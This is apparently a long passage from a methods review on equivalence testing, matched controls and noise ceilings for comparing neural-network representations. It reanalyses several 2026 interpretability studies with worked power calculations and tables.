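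More prompts cannot make up for too few training runs. Suppose the difference between two training methods has a standard deviation of 0.02 from run to run, and of 0.3 from prompt to prompt within a run. With S pairs of runs and P different prompts for each pair, the standard error of the average difference is

√(0.02²/S + 0.3²/(S × P)).

| Pairs of runs | Prompts per pair | Apparent standard error, counting only prompts | Actual standard error |
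|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.007 |

With a single pair of runs, adding prompts makes the estimate look more precise, but the team learns little more about the training methods. Spreading the same 10,000 prompts over ten pairs would cut the standard error to about a third.

Ternovtsii and Bilak's equivalence tests resampled 50 batches of validation text and kept the trained models fixed. The same method found a significant difference between two runs of one design that differed only in their seed. It measured only the uncertainty from the choice of texts, so it could not separate the effect of the seed from the effect of the design.

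They report the perplexity of every design for three seeds, so we can repeat their test with seeds as the unit. If we pair the runs by seed, all ten 90% intervals still lie inside a margin of 1, and none extends beyond 0.83. Their conclusion therefore holds with the correct unit, although with three seeds it relies heavily on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed.

Bonás and colleagues had 800 responses for each main condition, from 40 scenarios, each in five languages and with four random seeds for the generated text. Some scenarios were variants of each other, so they grouped the scenarios into 19 families and resampled whole families. For the first row of the table above, this gave a 95% interval of 68.4 to 81.2 points. Treating every response as independent would have given about 73.6 to 79.5, less than half as wide. In this comparison, the 796 labelled responses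 provided about as much information as 170 independent ones.

Ferrara's main estimate used 11,216 pairs of trials, all from two models. Resampling the trials gives a precise answer for those models but not for language models in general. Another experiment covered eight models with only 508 pairs, and its interval for d′, from −0.041 to 0.043, was about 19 times as wide as the main estimate's.

Habbati and colleagues averaged over three seeds and counted each forgotten class as one observation, so their tests had a sample size of ten. This supports a claim about similar classes in the network they tested, but all the results come from one architecture.

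### How many units are enough?

The power of an equivalence test is the probability that it will show equivalence when the true difference is negligible. It depends on the ratio of the margin to the standard deviation of the paired differences. If the two are equal and the true difference is zero, TOST has the following power:

| Matched pairs | Critical value | Probability of showing equivalence |
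|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.31 | 9% |
| 3 | 2.92 | 13% |
| 5 | 2.13 | 29% |
| 10 | 1.83 | 79% |

A team with three pairs of training runs would therefore fail to show equivalence 87% of the time, even if the two methods were identical on average. With ten runs of each method, it would usually succeed. Equivalence is harder to show with a small sample because the average is less precise and the critical value is higher to allow for a poorly estimated standard deviation. Failing the test with two or three seeds is therefore very weak evidence that two methods differ.

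For larger samples, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is approximately

n = (2.93 × s/δ)²,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, δ is the margin and the true difference is zero. The constant is the sum of 1.645, for the 5% error rate, and 1.28, which leaves a 10% chance of failing on each side. Halving the margin quadruples the number of pairs.

The required sample size grows further if the true difference is not zero, because the difference is then closer to the edge of the margin. In the honesty example, the standard deviation was 0.02 and the narrower margin was 0.015. The researcher would need about 17 topics, after a small-sample correction, if the true difference were zero, and about 50 if it were 0.008, as observed.

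Habbati and colleagues' recovery scores on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of about 13 points across classes. They calculated that a 5-point margin would need about 40 classes for 80% power, four times as many as they had. Their calculation appears to give each one-sided test 80% power separately, in which case both would pass only about 60% of the time. For an 80% chance that both pass, the formula above gives 58 classes.

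They relied instead on a less variable measure, the share of pictures that a linear probe could still classify correctly. The three methods differed by at most 0.6 points on this measure on CIFAR-100, and all pairs passed the equivalence test with only ten classes. Switching to a more precise measure can take less work than collecting more data, but it helps only if the new measure still measures what the claim is about.

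### Permutation tests with few directions

Permutation tests do not assume normality, but they cannot produce small p-values from very small samples. To test whether n concept directions in one model match the same concepts in another, a researcher can shuffle the concept labels. There are n! possible pairings, including the real one, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/n!.

For paired differences, the researcher can randomly reverse their signs instead. To test whether the average difference is as large as the margin δ, the researcher first subtracts δ from each difference. If the true differences were symmetric around δ, each result would be equally likely to be positive or negative. With n pairs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is therefore 1/2ⁿ.

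| n | Shuffling n concept labels | Reversing the signs of n differences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.00002 | 0.004 |

With three or four seeds, a sign-reversal version of TOST cannot establish equivalence at the 5% level, however similar the results are. The three-seed reanalysis above could do so only because it relied on the t-distribution, which assumes normality.

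With three directions, there are only six arrangements to try, so running more shuffles can't lower this floor on the p-value. When the floor comes from running too few shuffles, a researcher can lower it by running more, such as 2,000 instead of 200.

### Equal averages and different items

Two models with the same accuracy can fail on different questions. If both answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, they may fail on the same 200 questions or on two separate sets of 200. In the second case, exactly one model is right on each of 400 questions.

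When Bonás and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards harmful actions, they also tested it on 914 legitimate tasks that required tools. With the direction based on the model's own labels, the number of correct answers fell from 834 to 823. Correctness changed on 45 tasks (4.9%), but accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points because the 17 answers that became correct offset some of the 28 that became incorrect.

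Averages over classes can hide differences in the same way. In the unlearning study, SalUn and the random choice of weights differed by an average of 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, but for one seed they differed by 5.7 points on pictures of frogs, more than the margin.

The amount of disagreement also determines how many items a claim about accuracy needs. If two models differ in correctness on a fraction q of n independent items, the standard error of their accuracy difference is about √(q/n). For Llama's 914 tasks, the 90% interval runs from a loss of 2.4 points to no loss, so the data do not establish equivalence within 2 points. A claim with that margin needs roughly the following number of items for 80% power:

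| Items on which only one model is correct | Items needed if the true difference is zero | Items needed if it is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,100 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 2,100 | 6,200 |
| 20% | 4,300 | 12,400 |

If two models guess independently on two-option questions, exactly one of them is right half the time, so the test would need about 10,700 items even with no true difference. This may partly explain why only one of nine comparisons passed when Ternovtsii and Bilak tested three of their routing designs on three question-answering benchmarks with a margin of 2 points. The models performed close to chance on two of the benchmarks, and accuracy differed by as much as 2.9 points.

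A test of equal accuracy is enough if only the number of errors matters. If a team wants to replace one probe with another without changing which conversations get flagged, it should set a margin on the disagreement rate. Random variation in training also causes disagreement, so the team needs to know how often probes from two runs of the same training procedure disagree.

### Many comparisons

A team that tests many pairs and reports only those that pass needs to correct for multiple testing, as with the search over ten layers in the previous section. If the true difference equals the margin for each of ten independent pairs, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

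The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. Bonás and colleagues used it for their five equivalence claims, allowing each one-sided test an error rate of 1%. They therefore used 98% intervals rather than the usual 90%.

The same correction widens the intervals in tests of difference and tests of equivalence, but with opposite consequences. It makes equivalence harder to establish, whereas in a test of difference it makes a non-significant result more likely. Bonás and colleagues had planned 18 tests of difference, six of which compared the two directions. All six corrected intervals included zero, and the team rightly did not present this as evidence of equality. The interval for reducing harmful actions in Llama ran from −7.01 to 3.15, slightly beyond the later margin of 7 points. These intervals were wider than five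 equivalence claims require, but they show how close the result came to depending on the number of comparisons.

### What to preregister

Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results. For an equivalence test, the plan should state the margin and the reason for it, the measure, the unit of analysis, the sample size and the comparisons that will count. It should also specify when to stop adding seeds, so that researchers cannot continue until the test passes, and how to handle missing data, such as the unreadable answers in Ferrara's study.

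A rule set in advance can still be flawed. Ferrara's software checked its linear probes by retraining them on shuffled labels, and reported a failure if any shuffled probe's accuracy differed from chance by more than 0.1. The largest such difference tends to grow with the number of shuffles. For the two models, it was 0.125 and 0.104 after five shuffles, and 0.229 and 0.208 after 200. Running more shuffles therefore made the check harder to pass, even though it gave a better estimate of chance. Ferrara left the failure in the published results, explained the mistake, and compared the real probes with the whole distribution of shuffled ones instead. The real probes exceeded chance by 0.458 and 0.250, more than any shuffled probe did.

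It also matters whether the test data have been used before. Bonás and colleagues kept related scenarios together when they divided their data, and used separate sets to compute the directions, choose the layer, choose the steering strength and measure the final effects. But the final scenarios had appeared in earlier screening, and the team had already seen some results on them. They therefore say their later measurements on the largest Llama model are not an independent replication.

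## Which controls separate the same representation from a related one?

A random control can show that two representations are related. To show that they share the content a claim is about, researchers need matched controls, which differ from the representations being tested only in that content. Suppose a team claims that two datasets yield the same honesty direction. A matched control could be a confidence direction computed from texts of the same length and format. If the two honesty directions are no closer to each other than they are to the confidence direction, their similarity is not evidence that they represent honesty specifically.

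### Rival explanations and their controls

Each control rules out one alternative explanation for a similarity or an effect. The table orders these explanations from those unrelated to content to those closest to the claim.

| Control | Passing shows that the result does not come from | Passing leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of the same length | the size of the change to the activations | whether any direction along which activations normally vary would do the same |
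| Random vector with the statistics of real activations, or an SAE feature that is active equally often | the general statistics of activations | whether any meaningful direction would do the same |
| Random text of the same length and format | the length or layout of the text | whether any ordinary text would do the same |
| Word vectors computed without context | associations of the individual words | whether richer associations between words are enough |
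| Prompt with the same answer but a different task | the answer | whether other content of the prompt is responsible |
| Different item from the same category | the language, topic or style of the category | whether a more similar item would do the same |
| Closest related concept | whatever the two concepts have in common | whether an untested concept is closer still |

A direction that passes a control near the bottom of the table may still fail the ones above it. For example, texts about pain and texts about fear use different words, so a direction could separate them by vocabulary alone. Comparing against a related concept also rules out length and format as explanations only if the researchers matched the texts on those properties.

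### Four controls for attention heads

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested whether attention heads carry the operation a prompt asks for, such as addition. The study used three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

Researchers often assign a role to a head on the basis of three findings. Ablating the head harms the task, a probe can decode the task from its activations, and restoring the original activations repairs the harm. Quirke added a stricter test, which copies the head's activations from a source prompt into a target prompt that asks for a different operation. If the head carries the operation, the model should now give the answer that the source operation would produce. Four controls help to interpret the result:

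| Control | Inserted into the target prompt | Meaning of a large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | The target's own activations | The procedure itself disturbs the model |
| Matched random | A random change of the same size | Any change of this size would do |
| Same answer | Activations from a prompt with the same answer but a different operation | The activations carry the answer |
| Same computation | Activations from a differently worded prompt for the same operation | The activations carry general context |

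The same-computation control changed the interpretation of a result on clock-time questions in Qwen2.5-7B. The most important head met all three of the usual conditions, and restoring its activations at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it. Copying its activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source answer by 1.209, making that answer about 3.4 times as probable. The increase was larger, at 1.338, when both prompts asked for the same operation, so the head had apparently moved general information about the source prompt rather than addition specifically.

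Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads whose activations at the prompt's tokens were needed for the task. None passed the transfer test. In five cases, the log-probability of the source answer fell or barely changed. In the other three, controls had comparable effects.

The same-answer control undermined a different finding in Qwen. A small subspace in one head distinguished questions such as "which is largest?" from "which is smallest?". Adding its activations from another question raised the log-probability of that question's answer by up to 0.222, with larger increases at stronger doses. Same-answer controls had comparable effects, so the dose-dependent increase is not good evidence that the subspace has a causal role. On ten questions where the model was nearly undecided, the intervention never changed its top answer.

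Some heads may still carry an operation despite these results. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and the head results have no confidence intervals. A failed transfer is also hard to interpret unless the method can detect a successful one. To check this, Quirke added a vector known to encode a task to prompts that did not specify one, and the success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. But the same vector had no effect on prompts that explicitly requested the opposite task, and the head tests also used prompts with a conflicting request.

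### Emotion concepts without a network

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used static word vectors as a control for surface words. A static vector summarises which other words a word tends to appear with and stays the same in every context, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each text by the average of its words' vectors, which discards word order and requires no language model.

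One target was a study in which Sofroniew and colleagues found directions in Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 that predict a story character's emotion. To capture concepts rather than words, they had told the model that wrote the stories never to use the emotion's name or its synonyms. These stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that a different model had written under the same instructions for an independent replication.

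For each emotion, Barenholtz computed a difference-of-means direction from the static vectors and tested it on stories about new topics. A second set of directions used only the static vectors of the emotions' names, not stories. The ranges in the table cover three published collections of word vectors.

| Source of the direction | AUROC | Accuracy in choosing among 12 emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.84–0.88 | 41–51% |
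| Name of the emotion | 0.75–0.80 | 28–33% |
| Chance | 0.50 | 8% |

Banning a word evidently does not remove the other words that usually appear with it. A story about grief that never uses the word "grief" may still mention a funeral and an empty chair. In a collection of human-written comments, deleting every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the AUROC by only about 0.01.

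The same problem affects claims of sameness, because directions from two sets of stories could agree just because both sets use similar words for each emotion. A team could check this by computing a direction from the static vectors of one set and using it to sort the other set. If this direction sorts the stories as well as the network's does, the agreement between datasets is not evidence of a shared concept beyond vocabulary. The team should compare AUROCs rather than cosines, because static vectors have only a few hundred dimensions and cosines are harder to compare across spaces of different sizes.

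Barenholtz also used averaged static word vectors to reanalyse a study by Tagliabue and colleagues, who had found pain directions in 25 language models. The static vectors separated sentences about pain from the study's main control sentences with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the language models. But they separated pain from intense positive experiences with an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.71, whereas all 25 language models could make this distinction. This suggests that the language models represent something about pain that the static vectors miss, although static vectors are a weak model of word associations and a better one might close more of the gap.

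Another way to use static vectors is to predict a network's activations from them and remove the predicted part. Barenholtz did this for Llama-2-7B's activations on place names. Before the removal, a linear probe explained 88% of the variance in the places' latitude and longitude. Afterward, it explained between 27% and 39%. The removed part contained at most a third of the variance in the activations. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions made almost no difference, so the amount removed does not explain the drop.

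### Prompt length and a reversed conclusion

Solved examples in a prompt usually help a language model, but they sometimes make its answers worse. One explanation is that the examples push the model's activations away from those that lead to the right answer. If so, models whose activations shift more should benefit less from examples.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, tested this prediction with models that sorted Ukrainian news stories by topic. Ovcharov measured the shift as one minus the cosine between a model's activations with and without examples in the prompt, taken where the model gives its answer. Because the examples made the prompts five to eight times as long, Ovcharov also measured the shift with random text of the same length in their place, and subtracted that from the shift with examples.

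The random-text control mattered most for Llama 3.3 70B, whose accuracy fell from 58.3% to 55.9% when it saw examples. Its activations shifted by 0.319 with the examples and by 0.252 with random text, which is 79% as much. In nine of the 12 models measured, random text shifted activations at most a third as much as the examples did.

After the subtraction, the remaining shift correlated positively with the benefit from examples across the ten models with usable answers (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.043). Ovcharov concludes that models benefit more when their activations respond more to the content of the examples, the opposite of what the original explanation predicts.

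However, the control reversed only the expected sign. The measured correlation for the raw shift was already positive, at 0.20, although far from significant. The 0.65 is a rank correlation, and the same statistic computed from the published raw shifts is about 0.41. The subtraction changed the order of the models only by moving Llama from fifth place to last, so the whole increase from 0.41 to 0.65 depends on one model.

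Random text also lacks the grammar of real examples and is far less predictable, and either difference could shift the activations. Ovcharov suggests shuffled examples or examples with wrong labels as closer controls. The subtraction also assumes that length contributes equally to both shifts, but random text could move the activations in a different direction from the examples. Controlling for length is still useful when comparing two task states, since two long prompts may produce similar activations partly because both are long.

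### A different problem in the same language

*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) studied whether models use interchangeable features when they solve the same maths problem in different languages. The researchers trained SAEs on activations from five models solving problems in six languages. They then took the features active in both languages of a pair and replaced their strengths in one language with those from the other.

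If the features are interchangeable, the model's next-token probabilities should hardly change. The team measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities, and divided it by the number of shared features. One control used strengths from a different problem in the same donor language, to account for the language and the general style of solving maths problems. Another kept the same features but shuffled their strengths. The table shows the results for ordinary SAEs in thousandths, and lower numbers mean less disruption.

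| Model and layer | Same problem | Different problem | Shuffled strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, layer 29 | 8.8 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, layer 24 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 17 | 14.4 | 20.6 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, layer 25 | 9.4 | 10.6 | 12.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 21 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 64.5 |
| Phi-3-mini, layer 3 | 6.1 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Phi-3-mini, layer 15 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

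The team ran the same tests on a second kind of SAE, trained to produce similar features for the same problem in every language. Across both kinds, the same problem was less disruptive than a different problem in 12 of 14 cases, and than shuffled strengths in 13 of 14.

A pass in these counts can mean that shuffling was seven times as disruptive as the real replacement, as in Gemma, or only 3% more disruptive, as in layer 3 of Phi. None of the comparisons has a confidence interval.

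The control with a different problem also does not rule out the shared answer as an explanation. Translations of one problem have the same numerical answer, which the recorded reasoning could state, while a different problem usually has a different answer. Bogdanov and Huang found that many of the most consistently shared features responded to punctuation or phrases near the answer, which makes this explanation more plausible. A different problem with the same answer would be a better control.

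### A related task that uses the same heads

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, compared prompts that describe a task with prompts that give examples of it. They looked for attention heads whose output, when translated into words, names the task. For example, one head in Llama-3.1-8B produces words like "cities" when the task is to name a country's capital. Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for both kinds of prompt.

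This overlap is weak evidence of a shared task representation, because similar but distinct tasks also share many of these heads. For example, the head that produces "cities" when the task is to name a capital produces "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker.

Yang and colleagues then patched the heads' activations into prompts that contained a country's name but no task. They averaged the activations over many prompts so that the patch would carry the task and not a particular answer. Activations from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts. As a control, they patched in activations from a related task, such as naming the country's currency, and these did not have the same effect.

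The related-task control rules out the explanation that activating these heads in any way would be enough. It also makes a general signal for "recall a fact about this country" unlikely, since both tasks would need one. It doesn't establish whether instructions and examples produce practically equivalent activations, because the team set no equivalence margin. The result also concerns only part of each task's representation. Earlier work found another group of heads that represent tasks, and instructions and examples mostly use different heads in that group.

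### When a control does as well as the real thing

A control sometimes scores higher than the item it is meant to match. In *DiRGeo*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) studied how image models represent gradual changes, such as an object appearing in a scene. From sequences of ten images, they learned a field for each kind of change. The field is a rule that assigns a direction of movement to each point in activation space. They then tested how often the field's direction was closer to the actual movement between two images than to the reverse movement. Guessing would score 50%.

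Across image models and layers, accuracy ranged from 64.1% to 92.7% for changes to real objects and from 67.6% to 99.8% for controls that replaced the object with a blob or with a scrambled or blurred version of it. Ahtesham and Zhong therefore say that a strong directional preference does not establish that a field depends on the meaning of the image. A blob may cause more regular changes than a real object.

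A real object and its control can both give high accuracy even if their fields differ, since each field only has to predict its own kind of change. Researchers have to compare the fields' preferred directions at the same points to tell whether they are the same. Ahtesham and Zhong did this for two sequences that begin and end with the same images. In one, a real object fades in, and in the other, it moves in from the side. In DINOv2, one of the image models, the average cosine between the two fields was 0.81 in an early layer and 0.16 in the last. The same comparison between a real object and its blob would separate a shared response to the object from a shared response to any change in that part of the image.

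### Similarity within matched groups

Measures such as CKA and RSA compare whole representations, so there may be no single direction to use as a control. Researchers can instead repeat the measurement within groups of inputs that share a property such as topic or syntax.

A hypothetical example shows why it is necessary to control for topic. Suppose the distance between two sentences in each of two models is the sum of a part that depends on their topics and a part that depends on everything else. The topic part is identical in both models and accounts for 80% of the variance in distances, while the other part is unrelated across the models. The distances correlate at 0.8 over all pairs of sentences, which looks like strong agreement, but the correlation is zero within a single topic.

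The team could also detect this by shuffling sentences only within their topics. The correlation would stay at 0.8, showing that topic accounts for all of the agreement.

Wu and Khosla made such a comparison for their 16 language models. They built 150 groups of sentences for each of five properties, with 50 variants of one original sentence in each group. The RSA score across the original sentences, which varied freely, was 0.48. The average scores within groups were:

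| Held constant within a group | Mean RSA |
|---|---|
| Task or correct response | 0.52 |
| Meaning | 0.50 |
| Context of the surrounding text | 0.46 |
| Relations, with different people or things | 0.44 |
| Grammatical form | 0.33 |

These models agree about as well on paraphrases of one sentence as on unrelated sentences, so differences in topic cannot account for all of their similarity. The relevant group of sentences depends on the claim. A team claiming that models represent meaning in the same way should hold grammatical form constant and let meaning vary. The relevant score is then 0.33, not 0.48, and vocabulary could still explain some of it because the words vary along with the meaning.

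A lower score within a group does not always mean weaker agreement. Sentences in a matched group may differ less from each other, so the same amount of noise reduces the correlation more. Researchers should therefore report how much the distances vary in each group.

### Can a control be too strict?

Closely related concepts may share part of a representation. Pain and fear are both unpleasant, and a network might represent that unpleasantness only once. If it does, researchers who require the pain and fear directions to have nothing in common would reject a correct account of how the network represents pain.

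Controls can also make the two concepts look more distinct than they are. In Tagliabue and colleagues' study, subtracting the average of the control texts, which included texts about fear, gave a cosine of only 0.12 between the pain and fear directions. The cosine was 0.58 when both directions were measured from a common neutral baseline. Barenholtz found the same pattern in static word vectors.

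Gemma's failure of the control in the maths experiment is similarly hard to interpret. About 90% of its active features were the same in two languages whichever problem it was solving, so the agreement was not specific to the problem. Gemma may have a general representation of mathematical reasoning that all languages share, or the features may record only the format of a solution. The failure therefore does not show that the languages have separate representations.

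The objection is a good reason not to demand that controls show no similarity or effect. Researchers can instead report how far the real comparison exceeds the strongest control, with a confidence interval. Here are three invented results for two honesty directions, where the strongest control is a confidence direction:

| Cosine between honesty directions | Cosine with confidence | Gap and 95% interval | Interpretation |
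|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 (0.18 to 0.32) | Much more similar than the control |
| 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | Slightly more similar |
| 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.18) | Undecided |

A pass-or-fail rule would treat the top two results the same, although they support very different claims. The middle result might mean that the network hardly distinguishes honesty from confidence, or that the datasets don't separate the two. The gap shows how much of the similarity is specific to honesty, but not which of these explanations is correct. Even the large gap is not evidence of practical equivalence, which has to be tested against its own margin.

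The result depends heavily on which controls the researchers include. Ahtesham and Zhong compared their learned fields with simpler ones that always point towards a single end state. The learned fields did significantly better than one such field in 169 of 170 cases, but significantly better than the best of five in only 132.

Choosing the strongest control after seeing the results can distort the interval. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the control on separate data or by reporting the gap over every control. As with TOST, researchers don't need to correct for multiple tests if the claim requires the real comparison to beat every control.

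Barenholtz reports gaps of this kind for the places mentioned above and for historical figures. The strongest control also used static vectors, but for Wikipedia articles instead of words, so two people with the same name had different vectors. The table gives the share of variance that a linear probe explained.

| Representation | Latitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|
| Average of static word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
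| Static vector of the Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Llama's advantage over the word vectors was large for both properties. Its advantage over the article vectors was 0.11 for the places' coordinates (95% interval 0.07 to 0.24) and 0.01 for the year of death (95% interval −0.04 to 0.05). Barenholtz obtained these intervals by resampling whole countries and centuries.

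With a margin of 0.06, Llama and the article vectors would count as practically equivalent in probe performance for year of death, though not necessarily in representation. However, the article vectors had an advantage because Barenholtz supplied the correct article for each person, while Llama had to identify the person from the name.

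## How similar are two estimates of one and the same representation?

Researchers compute representations from limited data, so even two estimates of the same representation rarely have a similarity of 1. If a team computes an honesty direction from 1,000 texts and then again from 1,000 new texts of the same kind, the two directions will differ slightly. The similarity between such repeats is called the noise ceiling. Without it, a team cannot tell whether a cosine of 0.8 between two honesty directions reflects a real difference or only noise in the estimates.

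### How sampling error lowers a cosine

Suppose u is the difference of means a team would find with unlimited texts. The team's estimate from a finite sample is u + e, where e is the sampling error. In a layer with thousands of neurons, the small errors from each neuron can together make e longer than u.

In an invented example, a layer has 4,096 independent neurons, each with a standard deviation of 1 among texts of the same kind, and u has a length of 5. With n honest and n dishonest texts, the expected squared length of e is 2 × 4,096/n. The reliability of the estimate is the share of its expected squared length that comes from u:

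r = ‖u‖² / (‖u‖² + expected ‖e‖²).

It is also roughly the cosine between two independent estimates of u. The last column shows how well a typical estimate would sort new texts.

| Texts per side | Expected squared length of the error | Reliability | AUROC on new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82 | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 8.2 | 0.75 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.9997 |

With 100 texts per side, two estimates of the same direction have a cosine of 0.23, but either one separates new honest texts from dishonest ones very well. The two groups are so far apart along u that even a direction poorly aligned with u can separate them. A high AUROC is therefore not evidence of a high noise ceiling.

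### The ceiling for two noisy estimates

Now suppose the team compares its estimate of u with an estimate of another direction, v, which has an error f. If e and f are independent and average zero, they add nothing to the expected product of the two estimates, which remains u·v. They do make both estimates longer, so the cosine shrinks:

expected cosine ≈ cos(u, v) × √(r_u × r_v),

where r_u and r_v are the two reliabilities. The approximation works well in high-dimensional spaces, where the lengths of the estimates vary little from sample to sample. If u and v point the same way, their true cosine is 1 and the expected cosine is √(r_u × r_v), which is the noise ceiling. Dividing an observed cosine by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true cosine. Statisticians call this the correction for attenuation.

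Much of the work on noise ceilings comes from neuroscience, where researchers compare a model's noise-free predictions with noisy brain recordings. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) explains that two recordings of the same response correlate at the reliability r, but a perfect prediction correlates with one recording at √r. With a reliability of 0.64, the ceiling is 0.64 for two recordings and 0.80 for a perfect model. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers often confuse the two ceilings.

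To estimate a reliability, a team can divide its texts into two random halves, compute a direction from each and take the cosine. This understates the reliability of the full estimate, because each half has twice the error variance. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

r_full = 2 r_half / (1 + r_half).

For example, if the halves have a cosine of 0.60, the reliability of the full estimate is about 0.75. Averaging over many random splits is best, since a single split may be unusual.

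*Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026) applies the correction to a comparison between an image model and the average brain responses of 61 people. The two halves of the brain data correlated at 0.578, which gives a reliability of 0.732 for the full sample. The model's correlation with the brain data was 0.390, and dividing by √0.732 raises it to 0.456. Noise in the brain data therefore explains only a small part of the gap between 0.390 and 1.

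The preference directions that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to two halves of the same users had a cosine of only 0.372. If the halves were comparable samples, that figure estimates the ceiling on the cosine between directions each fitted to half the users, so it does not suggest that the halves had different preferences.

### Errors that the two estimates share

The formula fails if the errors are not independent. This can easily happen when a team subtracts the same neutral baseline to compute two concept directions, because any error in the baseline affects both.

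In the example with 100 texts per side, suppose the true directions for honesty and confidence are perpendicular and each have length 5. If the team uses the same 100 neutral texts as the baseline for both, the shared error adds about 41 to the dot product of the two estimated directions, which each have a squared length of about 107. The expected cosine is therefore about 0.38 instead of 0. Using separate neutral texts for each direction would remove this bias.

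Overlapping data can inflate the ceiling too. Neuroscientists often compute an upper bound on the ceiling by correlating each participant's data with the group average. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* points out that the average includes the participant's own data, so pure noise would give a correlation of about 1/√61, or 0.128.

Bootstrap resampling overstates reliability when the estimates are noisy, because the samples all come from the same original texts and the resampled directions share that sample's error. If the true reliability is 0.50, two bootstrap directions will have a cosine of about 0.67. Estimating the two directions from disjoint halves of the texts avoids this, although the difference is negligible when the reliability is close to 1.

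### Which differences count as noise?

The ceiling also depends on what the team changes between repeats. Scherbakov and colleagues computed directions from two writers' stories and got a cosine of about 0.87 between them. If the claim is that the writer makes no difference, the right ceiling is the agreement between directions from disjoint halves of the stories, which was above 0.99, so 0.87 falls well short. But if another team compared an English direction with a German one, using a different writer for each language, a cosine of about 0.87 would be the highest it could expect even if the language made no difference.

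Brain researchers face this problem when they treat different people as repeats of one measurement. Maier and colleagues show mathematically that one common estimator puts the ceiling too low if people differ systematically in how they respond, because it counts those differences as noise. They find that every existing method underestimates the ceiling in some settings.

Underestimating the ceiling is more dangerous than overestimating it when claiming that two representations are the same. If the true ceiling is 0.95 but a team estimates it at 0.85, an observed cosine of 0.84 would appear to be almost perfect agreement.

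### Emotion vectors in six related models

Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, used resampling to judge differences between models. The study covers three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 language model, each before and after instruction tuning (training to follow instructions). For each of 171 emotions, Hollowell computed a vector from 1,200 stories, then made a table of the cosines between the vectors for all pairs of emotions. Hollowell measured the similarity of two models as the cosine between their tables.

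To find out how much sampling alone would lower this score, Hollowell resampled the stories for each emotion and recomputed the vectors. The 1,000 resamples per model gave 500 pairs of estimates of the same table. In every model, at least 95% of these pairs scored 0.9976 or higher. Hollowell's nine comparisons between models, either of different sizes or before and after tuning, scored from 0.9917 to 0.9964.

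All six models therefore have nearly the same table of emotions, but the tables differ by more than resampling would produce. Their distance from perfect agreement was 1.5 to 3.5 times the distance at the 0.9976 threshold. The true differences may be slightly larger, because all the models processed the same stories, which probably made their errors more alike.

Judging by scores alone, all nine pairs would be close enough if a difference of up to 0.01 from the threshold were negligible. With a margin of 0.005, the least similar pair would not be close enough. Here too, "different" and "practically equivalent" can both be correct.

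The ceiling was very different for two other measures:

| Measure | Repeats within one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between tables of cosines (1 = same) | at least 0.9976 in 95% of pairs | 0.9917–0.9964 |
| Mismatch between the planes of the two main components (0 = same) | at most 0.0070 in 95% of pairs | 0.0048–0.049 |
| Agreement between groupings into ten families (1 = same) | 0.66–0.72 on average | 0.53–0.81 |

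For the last row, Hollowell grouped the emotions with a clustering method that starts from random points, and repeated it with different seeds. Repeated groupings of one model agree only slightly better than the 0.65 scored between two models, so on this measure the two models match about as well as repeats of one model do.

Hollowell also checked whether the similarity depended on using the same stories, by computing one model's vectors from half of the story topics and the other model's from the other half. A rotation fitted on most of the emotions still typically placed a held-out emotion nearest, or second nearest, to its own vector in the other model. However, a baseline that only counted words found the right emotion about 88% of the time on the same split. The models do agree, but much of that agreement could come from the stories' vocabulary.

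### Networks that compute the same function

A noise ceiling describes repeats of one measurement, but a positive control can also test whether a measure detects a kind of sameness that researchers created deliberately. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, did this with three trained image classifiers. He multiplied each neuron's activation by a random factor between 0 and 2 and adjusted the weights to compensate, so each altered network computed exactly the same function as the original.

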